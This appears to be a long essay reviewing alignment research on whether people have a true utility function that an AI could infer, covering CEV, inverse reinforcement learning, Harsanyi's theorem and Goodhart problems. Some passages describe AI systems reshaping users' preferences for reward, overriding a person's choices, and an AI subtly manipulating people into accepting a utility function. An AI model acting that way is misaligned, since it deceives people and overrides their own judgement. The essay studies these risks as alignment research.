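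As a remedy, Rosati suggested counting an idealization only if the actual person, thinking in ordinary good conditions, would accept it as relevant to her own good. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly has the AI extrapolate people only in ways they would want. Carlsmith replies that people may be as undecided about how to reflect as they are about what to value. Asking which method they would approve of after reflecting doesn't settle the matter, because many methods would pass that test. A person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing, since it led her to care about paperclips.

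A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested taking small steps, with the people at each step approving the next. People might first remove the risk of extinction and some kinds of destructive conflict, then let those in that safer position decide how to go on. The commenter admitted that even simple steps involve value judgements and that the method soon runs out of obvious improvements.

The most direct challenge to a single endpoint is path dependence: the result of reflection depends on the order of a person's experiences. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would call it an insight. Suppose the novel makes her distrust appeals to sympathy, whereas a year's work in a hospital would make her distrust arguments for egoism. She ends as an egoist if she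 reads the novel first and as an altruist if she works in the hospital first. She has the same information in both cases, so requiring full information does not determine which outcome reflects her true preferences.

Perhaps such cases are rare, and most paths of reflection lead to roughly the same values. Nobody has run the process, so there is little evidence. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that many people revise choices that break an axiom they accept. But people can make their own choices consistent and still disagree with each other, or with the people they would have become had they reflected differently.

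Carlsmith's other reply is to tolerate some disagreement among his possible idealized selves. He thinks it unlikely that many of them would want to eat as many bricks as they could, so devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake even if they disagreed about much else. This seems the best defence of full-information accounts, but it does not give each person one true utility function. If a person's possible idealized selves disagree about how to rank two options, her ranking has a gap, as it does when a set of utility functions represents incomplete preferences.

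Carlsmith concludes that his idealized selves are at most advisers. He has to choose which of them to trust, and that choice partly creates his values. If he is right, an AI searching for a person's true utility function would sometimes be looking for something the person had not yet decided.

### A standard that does not depend on us

Moral realists believe that some things are good regardless of what anyone wants. If they are right, a method of reflection is good when it leads people to the moral truth.

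In the comments on his essay, Carlsmith distinguishes internalist realism, on which people who reflected ideally would always come to value what is really good, from externalist realism, on which they might not. For example, if externalism is true and only pleasure and pain matter morally, a person could know every fact and still value knowledge for its own sake. Her preferences would then be wrong, even though her utility function described them correctly.

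Moral realism could therefore supply a correct standard of value without showing that a true human utility function exists. But an AI that considered only descriptions of human preferences might then have every person's utility function in its hypothesis space and still lack the correct moral standard.

Yudkowsky answers that if some moral argument would persuade anyone who listened with an open mind, the extrapolation would find it. This answer works for internalist realism but not for externalist realism. Carlsmith used to think that following one's idealized values was a safe policy on any of these views, because those values either define what is good, lead to it, or are at least one's best attempt at finding it. He now thinks this is too simple, because views about the nature of morality interact with moral questions at many levels.

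### Preferences that change, and systems that change them

People's preferences also change through age, habit and company, and an AI system that someone talks to every day may change them too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food, so the assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her present one.

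Carroll and colleagues model such cases by giving each state of mind θ its own reward function R_θ, which scores what the system does at each step. A designer then has to choose which state of mind's reward function to use. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would score the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the designer scores each step with the reward function Bob has at that step, converting him yields a positive total reward from the third step onwards.

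Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every step as a poet at −10.

They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

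| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | The system can shape the final judge, and earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Early preferences become fixed, or her later self is miserable |
| The person she would have become without the system | The system cannot help her improve on that course, and may still influence her badly |
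| The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| The person now, with no thought for later steps | The system may choose clickbait, and is less capable |
| One privileged set of preferences | Someone must choose the set, and pursuing it may move her away from it |
| Every state of mind she could reach | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

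Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged set of preferences. It gives a definite answer about what Alice truly prefers if there is one thing she would want on reflection. But her conversations with the assistant may affect which path her reflection takes, so the assistant would have to predict her values without steering her towards the ones it predicted.

The last objective in the table does not privilege anyone. It allows a policy π only if

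EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every state of mind θ the person could reach

and then picks a policy that no other permitted policy improves on for one state of mind without being worse for another. In Bob's case this allows only doing nothing, because the original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories.

Most people would say that Bob's original preferences should take priority. But the same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise until she takes it up, and many people would welcome being influenced in that way. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical description of a case may not determine the right objective. If so, a system could not identify the true utility function just by learning how a person would score everything in each state of mind. It would also need a judgement about which changes of mind are legitimate.

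The question was still open in December 2025, when Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) asked which preferences a system should optimize when a person's preferences change. They raised it in *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where they also said that most alignment work implicitly assumes a single set of values.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose, however, that everyone's reflection ended at one point, so that each person had a true utility function. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to combine such functions. It assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group must then rank lotteries by the expected value of

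W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions and a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights. If the group also prefers any lottery that some members prefer and none opposes, all the weights can be positive.

The proof uses a coin toss between two lotteries. Each member's expected utility for the toss is halfway between their expected utilities for the two lotteries. W is also halfway between its values for the two lotteries, because the group maximizes expected utility too. By the indifference condition, W depends only on the members' expected utilities. A function of those numbers that averages whenever they do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

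The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, disagree about what to build on an empty site.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum with equal weights | Sum with Ana's weight at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Library | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Car park | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Equal weights favour the library, but giving Ana five times Ben's weight favours the park. Both weightings are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. Requiring equal weights doesn't settle the choice, because utility functions have no natural scale. If Ana's were rescaled to run from 0 to 5, equal weights would favour the park.

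Harsanyi's own solution was to imagine an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of the group. She would have to compare being Ana without a park with being Ben without a car park. Preferences over lotteries do not supply that comparison, just as they did not for the two travellers who ranked their holidays identically.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the theorem leaves no room for fairness. If two patients need the only dose of a drug and have equal claims, W assigns the same value to giving it to the first patient as to tossing a coin, though many people think the toss is better. A defender can count the unfairness as part of the outcome, but then each person's utility function has to cover how the decision was made as well as who got the drug.

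### Eckersley's impossibility argument

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function at all. He relied on theorems from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest he discusses, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions:

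- Quality: some population in which everyone has a very good life is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members' lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make an outcome worse.
- Inequality aversion: if enough badly-off people live beside a well-off group, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, even if that is only a little above what the badly-off people had.
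- Egalitarian dominance: of two populations of the same size, one in which everyone is equal and better off than anyone in the other is better.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they produce a circle. Suppose the population in the quality condition is 1,000 people at welfare level 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a million people at level 1 makes the outcome no worse, by dominance addition. Putting all 1,001,000 people at level 2 is also no worse, if a million is enough for inequality aversion to apply. Raising everyone to level 3 is better, by egalitarian dominance. The final population must therefore be better than the original. But lives at level 3 are still barely worth living, so the quality condition requires the original population to be at least as good.

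Eckersley thinks that learning values from people would not avoid the problem, because supervisors who hold all four intuitions will express the same conflict in their judgements. He would let the system leave some comparisons undecided, or give a probability to each answer. He also proves that at least two links in the circle must be left undecided, because if only one is, the others settle it by transitivity in the wrong direction. He lists ways to act on an undecided comparison, including doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, and grants that none is ideal.

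However, the theorem does not rule out a true utility function. Adding up everyone's welfare ranks all these populations and breaks only the quality condition, because it implies the "repugnant conclusion" that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Some philosophers accept this, and in 2021 Stéphane Zuber, Dean Spears and a large group of colleagues argued that an adequate theory need not avoid it. Eckersley argues that it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a system while people disagree so much about it. This is a strong reason for designers to be cautious now, but whether a true function exists depends on whether people who reflected would all give up the same one of the four conditions.

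### A parliament of extrapolated people

Yudkowsky recognized that extrapolated people might treat each other badly. If 80 per cent of them turned out selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to prevent this with a list of rights, because he expected at least three out of any ten he wrote to be wrong. He suggested instead that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and decide only whether to switch the AI off.

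A later version of coherent extrapolated volition, described in a 2016 encyclopedia entry on the website Arbital, protects minorities by having a delegate for each person bargain in an imaginary parliament. Nick Bostrom had proposed such a parliament in 2009 for people unsure which moral theory is right. The plan with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain as though each plan's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives small groups some bargaining power.

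In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) argues that this version gives fanatics far too much influence. Suppose one person in a thousand wants everyone else to suffer as much as possible. These fanatics value the worst punishment the AI can devise at 1,000, a milder but still terrible punishment at 10 and no punishment at 0. Everyone else values the three outcomes at −1,000,000, −10 and 1.

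If there is no deal, the fanatics vote for the worst punishment and expect a value of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. The others expect 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000,000, or about −999. Both sides do better by agreeing on the milder punishment, which is worth 10 to the fanatics and −10 to everyone else. Nearly all the delegates therefore vote to punish almost everyone they represent. The milder punishment can be as terrible as the fanatics like, as long as the AI can devise a far worse one as a threat.

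Dropping the pretence of a random vote would remove the threat, but any stable majority, however narrow, could then do as it liked to everyone else. Cederborg proposes instead that the AI should ignore a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anyone with punishment. But the rule must specify which preferences are about a particular person, and most preferences about taxes, schools or noise affect somebody else. It must also specify whether her present self or her extrapolated self has to approve, and if reflection could take her to several different places, her extrapolated selves might disagree.

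## Armstrong's programme: constructing a utility function from human behaviour

An AI that predicts what people would want after reflection has to start from evidence about who they are now, and most of that evidence is behaviour. The standard way to use it is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and looks for a reward function that explains their actions. Stuart Armstrong, whose claims prompted Demski's post, has argued that behaviour alone can never reveal what a person wants. He then proposed constructing a utility function from other evidence, instead of searching for one that already exists.

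### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation. A planner p takes a reward function and produces a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. All her skill, bias and laziness belong to the planner, so her behaviour is

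π = p(R)

The system can observe π but must infer R without knowing p. To make this task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would teach it nothing more.

Suppose an office worker called Martin takes the escalator instead of the stairs at the station every day, and cake instead of fruit in the canteen. Three extreme pairs of planner and reward function explain these two choices perfectly.

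| Pair | Reward for escalator, cake | Reward for stairs, fruit | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent, with fixed habits | 0 | 0 | Picks the escalator and cake whatever the rewards are |

A friend of Martin's would probably reject all three. She knows that he loves cake, and that he would like to take the stairs for his heart but can't face them in the morning. She would give cake and the stairs a reward of 1, fruit and the escalator a reward of 0, and have the planner pick the higher reward unless that takes physical effort. Her account predicts the same behaviour as the other three.

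A system designed to help Martin would steer him towards the escalator and cake if it used the rational pair, towards the stairs and fruit if it used the anti-rational pair, and towards the stairs and cake if it used his friend's. If we change the sign of every reward in the friend's pair and add a planner that changes the signs back before it acts, the system would recommend the escalator and fruit. Each of the four combinations of advice therefore follows from a pair that fits Martin's behaviour.

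The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the rewards and always outputs the policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever the system does, its loss on some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

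### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This rule might seem to eliminate the anti-rational pair, which looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a hypothesis. A learner that prefers simple hypotheses can halve a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program.

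Suppose the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit Martin's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. A short extra instruction can apply the planner to the reward function to obtain his policy. Another can turn the policy into the rational pair by giving a reward of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. The other two extreme pairs are just as easy to build. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, each extreme pair needs at most 1,020 bits and is close to the simplest possible.

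The friend's pair is probably longer, because it has to specify which of Martin's choices are mistakes and how serious they are. One of the paper's examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds when someone presents the question differently, so the policy alone doesn't determine which account they would accept.

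If the friend's pair needed 1,100 bits, the prior would favour an extreme pair by a factor of 2⁸⁰. No observation could change this ratio, since both pairs predict the same behaviour. Martin's true reward function would be in the hypothesis space, but with far too little weight to affect what the system does.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the acceptable pair is longer, since nobody has formally defined "acceptable". But they prove that any pair and its reverse have almost the same length, because reversing the signs takes only a short instruction. This result is damaging even if the conjecture is false, because a system that gave R and −R equal weight would give every action an average score of zero.

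The results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the friend's pair was only two bits long, but she would already have to know which pair to favour. Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time leaves the extreme pairs simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it allows mixtures in which Martin follows fixed habits in some situations and is perfectly rational in others.

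### Normative assumptions

Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

Suppose Martin sighs at the top of the escalator and says he should have walked. The sigh and the remark are more behaviour, which the anti-rational pair can predict as well as any other pair can. They become evidence for his friend's account only if we assume that expressions of regret usually indicate mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions like this, with enough data, would let us infer the rest.

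Evidence from inside a person's head might also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but calling fits both. Someone who could read the program Alice was running could see whether it called when her estimated chance of winning was above or below a half. But this test relies on a variable labelled "chance of winning" that means what its name suggests, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

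Even the right reward function would not settle how far a system should intervene. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's reward function as putting her in a situation where her behaviour leads to much less reward than it could. Failing to make an imperfect person rational also counts as overriding, so a system could gain by taking control and making Martin climb the stairs. They admit that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

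The theorem limits what an observer can infer from behaviour, but it does not show that people have no preferences. It would also apply to a robot with a utility function written in its code, because someone who saw only the robot's behaviour could not rule out an anti-rational planner. A person could likewise have a true utility function that no amount of behaviour would reveal.

### What recent work can recover from behaviour

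The Boltzmann model of random errors is one normative assumption. Recent work in economics and machine learning has clarified how much an observer can learn after adopting it. *Dynamic discrete choice* is the economists' name for the same problem of inferring preferences from a series of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two fields, starting from this relation:

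log(π(a) / π(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b)

Here π(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) is the total reward she expects from taking it and then carrying on as usual. How often she picks tea over coffee therefore reveals only how much more she values tea. The two values could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100.

Recovering separate rewards for each step is harder still. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when the observer knows how the environment works and how much the person discounts the future, behaviour identifies her reward function only up to a "potential". A potential Φ gives every situation a number. If δ is her discount factor, we can add

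δ · Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

to the reward for each step without changing what she does. It is like paying a traveller a bonus when she enters a town and charging her for it when she leaves. Over a whole journey, everything cancels except the charge for the town where she started, which she can't change.

Researchers can pick one of these reward functions by convention, for example by setting the reward for one action to zero. This may be harmless while the environment stays the same. But the recovered reward function can include bonuses averaged over where each action used to lead. If the roads change, these bonuses may no longer cancel, and the system may recommend the wrong route.

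Beliefs cause a similar ambiguity, since someone who always carries an umbrella may hate getting wet or may overestimate the chance of rain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes cases in which researchers can treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs. For example, they can assume that a serving tennis player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. That assumption is reasonable in tennis, but Alice's poker game shows how it could fail elsewhere.

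A good fit does not confirm the Boltzmann model either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If a person does not choose the way the model assumes, the method still yields a definite reward function, but it may not be hers.

People who are still learning reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers "no-regret" learners, whose average results approach those of the best fixed choice. In general, an observer can infer only which action the learner prefers in each situation. A commuter who tries three routes and settles on one need not reveal whether the second-best was nearly as good or terrible. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the observer can limit the error in the inferred rewards, but the learner must know the exact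 value of every action, which people with limited time and attention do not.

All these methods can also make preferences look more complete than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that data collectors often force people to choose between options they cannot rank. If the woman with the job offers has to pick Lisbon or Oslo, the data will record a preference she doesn't have. She might discard every job she likes less than another, then choose among the rest by some secondary rule or at random. Her choices could vary from day to day without violating her incomplete preferences.

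*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) rejects utility functions as an explanation of behaviour. It argues that people infer what to do from memories, social norms and their sense of who they are, and that what we call their preferences result from this process. It appeals to Occam's razor, arguing that rational-choice theories must assume both a mechanism for maximising utility and a separate utility function for every context. This may be the better explanation of behaviour, but it resembles the pair in which Martin just follows habits, and a simple account of his habits would still leave open what would be good for him.

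### Building a function from mental models

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that no longer relied on behaviour alone. It begins with "partial preferences", which compare two situations in a person's mental model while everything else stays the same. Someone who avoids a dark alley because she imagines a mugging has a partial preference for not being mugged. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these parts of her thinking as her preferences is a normative assumption. The assumption avoids the planner-reward theorem because it uses mental models, which can differ between two people who behave identically.

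A person never has all her mental models in mind at once, so the procedure also counts those she would form if asked a short hypothetical question. Armstrong keeps the questioning short because a long series of questions could create preferences she did not have before. He would also give less weight to her answers about extreme situations, such as what she would want if plants were conscious, because her concepts may no longer apply there.

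The procedure then groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to cover all possible situations, puts the groups on a common scale and adds them together. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, change the weights. Suppose Martin's love of cake has a weight of 3 and his concern for his health a weight of 2, so his utility function favours cake over fruit at lunch. He also wishes he cared less about cake. If the procedure responds to this wish by halving the weight of his love of cake to 1.5, his utility function favours fruit. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, to 2.25, his utility function still favours cake.

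Armstrong thinks human preferences are very far from being a utility function. He wants his procedure to produce one mainly because he expects utility functions to remain stable in agents that can modify themselves, whereas other kinds of preference may drift until they happen to settle. The procedure corrects preferences that depend on false beliefs but, unlike coherent extrapolated volition, does not idealise anyone. A cruel person's utility function would still be cruel unless her meta-preferences opposed her cruelty.

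One commenter said he valued positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system had any. He doubted that standard machine learning could extend this partial preference to every possible universe. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet, and said the problem belonged to an earlier step, in which the procedure works out what the concepts in a person's head refer to. That step is as hard as interpreting Alice's program without labels.

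People may also reject any utility function that a machine tells them is theirs. Armstrong suggested involving them in constructing it. He even thought we might want an AI to subtly manipulate them into accepting it, if we were confident it was safe. A commenter replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and might rebel.

### In the hypothesis space by definition

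Armstrong agreed with Demski that his own claim to avoid Goodhart's law by tracking uncertainty requires realizability, but answered that his programme provides it. If the correct utility function is whatever the procedure produces, it is in the hypothesis space "by definition", provided the space is large enough to leave nothing out.

This answers Demski's doubt about existence. As long as the procedure always produces a function, there is something for the system to learn, and we can ask how close it has come. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the system's hypothesis space contains that function. Suppose the letting agency defines the flat-hunter's true utility function as the result of a careful interview. If the interview reveals that she cares about quiet, the resulting function is still missing from the agency's list of a hundred.

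The hypothesis space would need to contain every function the procedure could produce for anyone. With only ten partial preferences and eleven possible weights for each, there are 11¹⁰ combinations, or about 26 billion. Armstrong's construction involves millions of partial preferences, most of which nobody would ever observe.

A designer could avoid listing them by giving the system a description, such as "the function that this procedure would produce for this woman". The system could then refer to her utility function without knowing what it is, just as we can refer to the billionth prime number. But to act on the function, the system would have to estimate it, using hypotheses about her mental models and what they refer to. If none of these hypotheses were true, the system would again be misspecified, this time about her mind.

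The result also depends on the choice of procedure. Reducing the weight of Martin's love of cake by a half and by a quarter both seem reasonable, but they lead to different choices of lunch. Each procedure defines its own result as the "true" function, so comparing the result with that function could never reveal that the designer had chosen a bad procedure. Armstrong accepts that we could still judge a result good or bad by considerations the procedure had failed to capture, and he recommends checking for them. He hopes that all reasonable versions of the procedure would at least avoid disasters. This is a more plausible aim than finding a unique true function, but we would need evidence that reasonable versions agree about the cases that matter most.

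Demski suspected that a procedure designed without assuming realizability would be more robust. It would not need such an enormous hypothesis space, and it would fit better with the view that humans don't exactly have a utility function. He added that he had not fully absorbed Armstrong's point about construction and might change his mind.

### Several models of one person

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues in his five-post series *Reducing Goodhart* that people have no "True Values" for an AI to discover. A human being is a physical system, and to infer values from it we have to decide which atoms belong to the person, what to do when she contradicts herself, and how to extend her preferences to unfamiliar situations. Different decisions lead to different values, and no one set of decisions is uniquely correct.

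We normally apply Goodhart's law by comparing a measure with the goal it is supposed to track. Steiner argues that if people have no True Values, we can only compare the values inferred from one model of a person with those inferred from other reasonable models. He uses himself as an example. In a model of how he spends his days, he likes dancing. In a model of his bodily sensations, he likes the taste of sugar. A system that used only the model of his sensations might keep him at home eating sugar all day. We can call this a failure without knowing his True Values, because it is a bad outcome according to other good models of him.

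This approach changes how a system should make decisions. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, far above the score of any ordinary meal. If the models were competing guesses about one true set of tastes, he thinks averaging them would be right. If they are only useful descriptions, he would give more weight to the pessimistic ones and avoid situations where they disagree so much.

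A commenter replied that Steiner's arguments show only that a good description of a person's values is hard to find, not that none exists. The commenter also thought that Goodhart's law would be no less worrying if True Values did not exist, since warnings based on it usually assume the best case, in which they do. Another reader pointed out that avoiding unfamiliar situations may be impossible, because the future always differs from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies.

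Steiner also needs some way to combine the models. He wants the system to learn from people how they would like it to model them, and he accepts that this is circular and needs a starting point. A designer would have to choose that starting point, much as Armstrong has to choose his normative assumptions. The two proposals are similar in that both construct values that a person could accept. The main difference is that Armstrong wants to end up with a single utility function.

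### What "human values" refers to

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agrees that we can interpret a physical system in many ways, but argues that "human values" can still have a definite referent. He imagines programming a utility function into a robot. The robot has no goals at the level of atoms, and a description of its circuits might suggest different goals from a description of its code. Yet "the utility function I programmed into the robot" refers to one particular thing, because his understanding of the robot determines which level of description he means.

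A related argument is that babies learn words from very few examples, which would be impossible if they did not already group objects in similar ways. Another is that if two people in separate but identical rooms hear a word and point to the same object, the word probably refers to something real. The reply to both is that pointing works only with some method of matching words to patterns in the world, and different methods may assume different levels of detail.

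The robot example shows that a phrase can have many interpretations and still be meaningful. But Wentworth knows where to find the robot's utility function because he put it there, and nobody programmed humans this way. If asked to point to their values, some people might point to what they choose and others to the prices they set. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that these often conflict.

*The Pointers Problem* gives a case in which a person's preference does seem to have a definite object. An AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks the two about equally. Most people would agree that she still prefers the world without the genocide, and that her preference is about the world and not the pictures. But even if "what she wants" always referred to something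 definite, that wouldn't have to be a single utility function. For the woman with the job offers, it might be a set of functions that leaves Lisbon and Oslo unranked.

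## An agent that maximises a weighted average of candidate utility functions

About ten weeks before publishing his agenda for constructing a utility function, Armstrong argued that a system might behave safely without knowing the right one. It could spread its confidence over many candidate utility functions and choose the plan with the highest weighted average score. Such an agent is called a mixture maximiser here. Demski spends more of his reply on what a mixture maximiser would do, and raises his doubts about a "true" function near the end.

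### Uncertainty as a remedy

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that loses points for every turn it takes to reach a flag. It runs over a baby on the way, so its designers add a penalty for crushing babies. The robot then steers around the baby and smashes some vases, which the designers also valued. Each new rule makes the robot avoid one thing but otherwise behave much as before.

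Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the baby as an example of what people value. From a few labelled objects, it might estimate that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby, and take a more careful route. It could also allow for its designers' overconfidence. Suppose they value one object in three, but first say one in twelve, then one in nine after some breakages, then one in six. The robot can infer that each correction was too small and raise its estimate directly to one in three. Armstrong concludes that a system that properly accounted for all our uncertainty would no longer have a Goodhart problem.

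He had worked through a larger case in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. An agent has 1,000 units to invest in variables, with diminishing returns on each. It knows five variables that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of another 1,000, but not which 100. If its goal is the average of the five known variables, it invests 200 units in each and ignores everything else. If its goal is the expected average of all 105, it invests in the uncertain variables too, though it still neglects any that take many units to raise.

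### How an average can sacrifice the true function

Demski's first argument in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* is that an average of slightly wrong functions is just another slightly wrong function. It may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation, but he saw no reason why it would not eventually fail in the same way. Averaging does give an agent some reason to avoid plans that are terrible on any one candidate. How weak this reason can be is clear from an example with three candidates:

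| Plan | u₁ (weight 0.4) | u₂ (weight 0.4) | u₃ (weight 0.2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Modest plan | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Extreme plan | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |

The agent picks the extreme plan. Compared with the modest plan, it loses 60 points on u₃, which lowers the average by 12, but gains 40 on each of the other functions, which raises the average by 32. If u₃ is the true function, this is the worst plan available, even though u₃ was in the hypothesis space with a fifth of the weight. As Demski points out, a weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one function against another. It does not reserve a fifth of the available resources for u₃.

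A commenter replied that the agent would ask a person before taking such a risk. If one question would reveal whether u₃ was true, the agent could expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 points from asking first and 80 from going ahead, so it would ask unless asking carried a penalty of more than 12 points. Demski agreed that uncertainty gives the agent a reason to investigate. But no agent of this kind would accept an unlimited penalty to get information, and at some point the evidence it can gather may not distinguish between the remaining candidates, in which case it would choose the extreme plan.

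The commenter also doubted that a highly intelligent system would have ruled out every candidate on which such a plan scored badly. Demski answered that it need not have ruled them out, because the other candidates could outweigh them. Candidates learned from the same evidence will mostly give similar scores to familiar plans, but their scores for unfamiliar plans will differ more. There are many more unfamiliar plans, so a thorough search may well find one that scores exceptionally well on most candidates and terribly on the rest.

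Another commenter thought averaging would help when a designer had mistaken a side effect for a cause. Suppose an agent puts half its weight on endorphin levels in people's brains and half on some other measure of happiness. Anything that really makes people happy should raise both measures, whereas drugging them might raise only the first. This is a good argument when one plan can do well on both. But Demski gave the example of an agent with half its weight on paperclips and half on staples. If an object that serves as both takes more resources to make than either, the agent will make only paperclips or only staples.

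One could still defend the extreme plan as a sensible gamble, since it has the highest expected utility given the weights. Demski accepts this defence if the weights are objectively correct or express exactly what the designers believe. In practice, designers can only write down a prior and hope it is good enough. A broad prior would give every serious possibility some weight, but the designers would still need to know how much weight the true function requires.

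### How much weight is enough

Suppose every candidate scores plans from 0 to 1 and the true function has weight w. One plan scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others, so its average is 1 − w. Another scores 1 on the true function and 0 on the others, so its average is w. Demski's threshold is one half because below that weight the agent prefers the first plan, which has the lowest possible score on the true function.

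Just above the threshold, the true function's guaranteed score is small. If some available plan scores 1 on the true function u, the agent can always achieve an average of at least w. The other candidates can contribute at most 1 − w to that average, so the plan it chooses must satisfy

w · u(plan) + (1 − w) ≥ w, which means u(plan) ≥ 2 − 1/w

A weight of 0.6 therefore guarantees a true score of only a third, while a weight of 0.9 guarantees about 0.89.

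Demski noted that this worst case is too pessimistic, because plausible candidates should overlap with the true function. In the table, the modest plan scores 60 on every utility function, so the agent rejects the extreme plan if u₃ has a weight above 0.4.

Armstrong has also argued that ignoring a candidate can be reasonable. He imagines a robot that gives a weight of 50.1 per cent to a reward for standing on the left square and 49.9 per cent to a reward for standing on the right. It goes left and stays there. Before knowing the weights, someone who wanted it on the right would have accepted a policy of staying on the square with the larger weight, because that could have been either square and a robot that alternates wastes time moving between them. The argument assumes that the true function is as likely as its rival to get the larger weight. Armstrong expects this assumption to fail when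 learning favours simple functions, since the true one is probably complicated.

He replied directly to Demski that the one-half figure applies only if true utility rises roughly in proportion to resources. If utility instead falls steeply when something important runs short, protecting that thing takes few resources. Suppose an agent divides a budget between the true function, with a weight of 0.2, and a rival with a weight of 0.8. If each function's score equals its share of the budget, the rival gets everything. If each score is the square root of the share, the first resources matter most, and the agent gives the true function 1/17 of the budget, which is enough for about 24 per cent of its maximum score.

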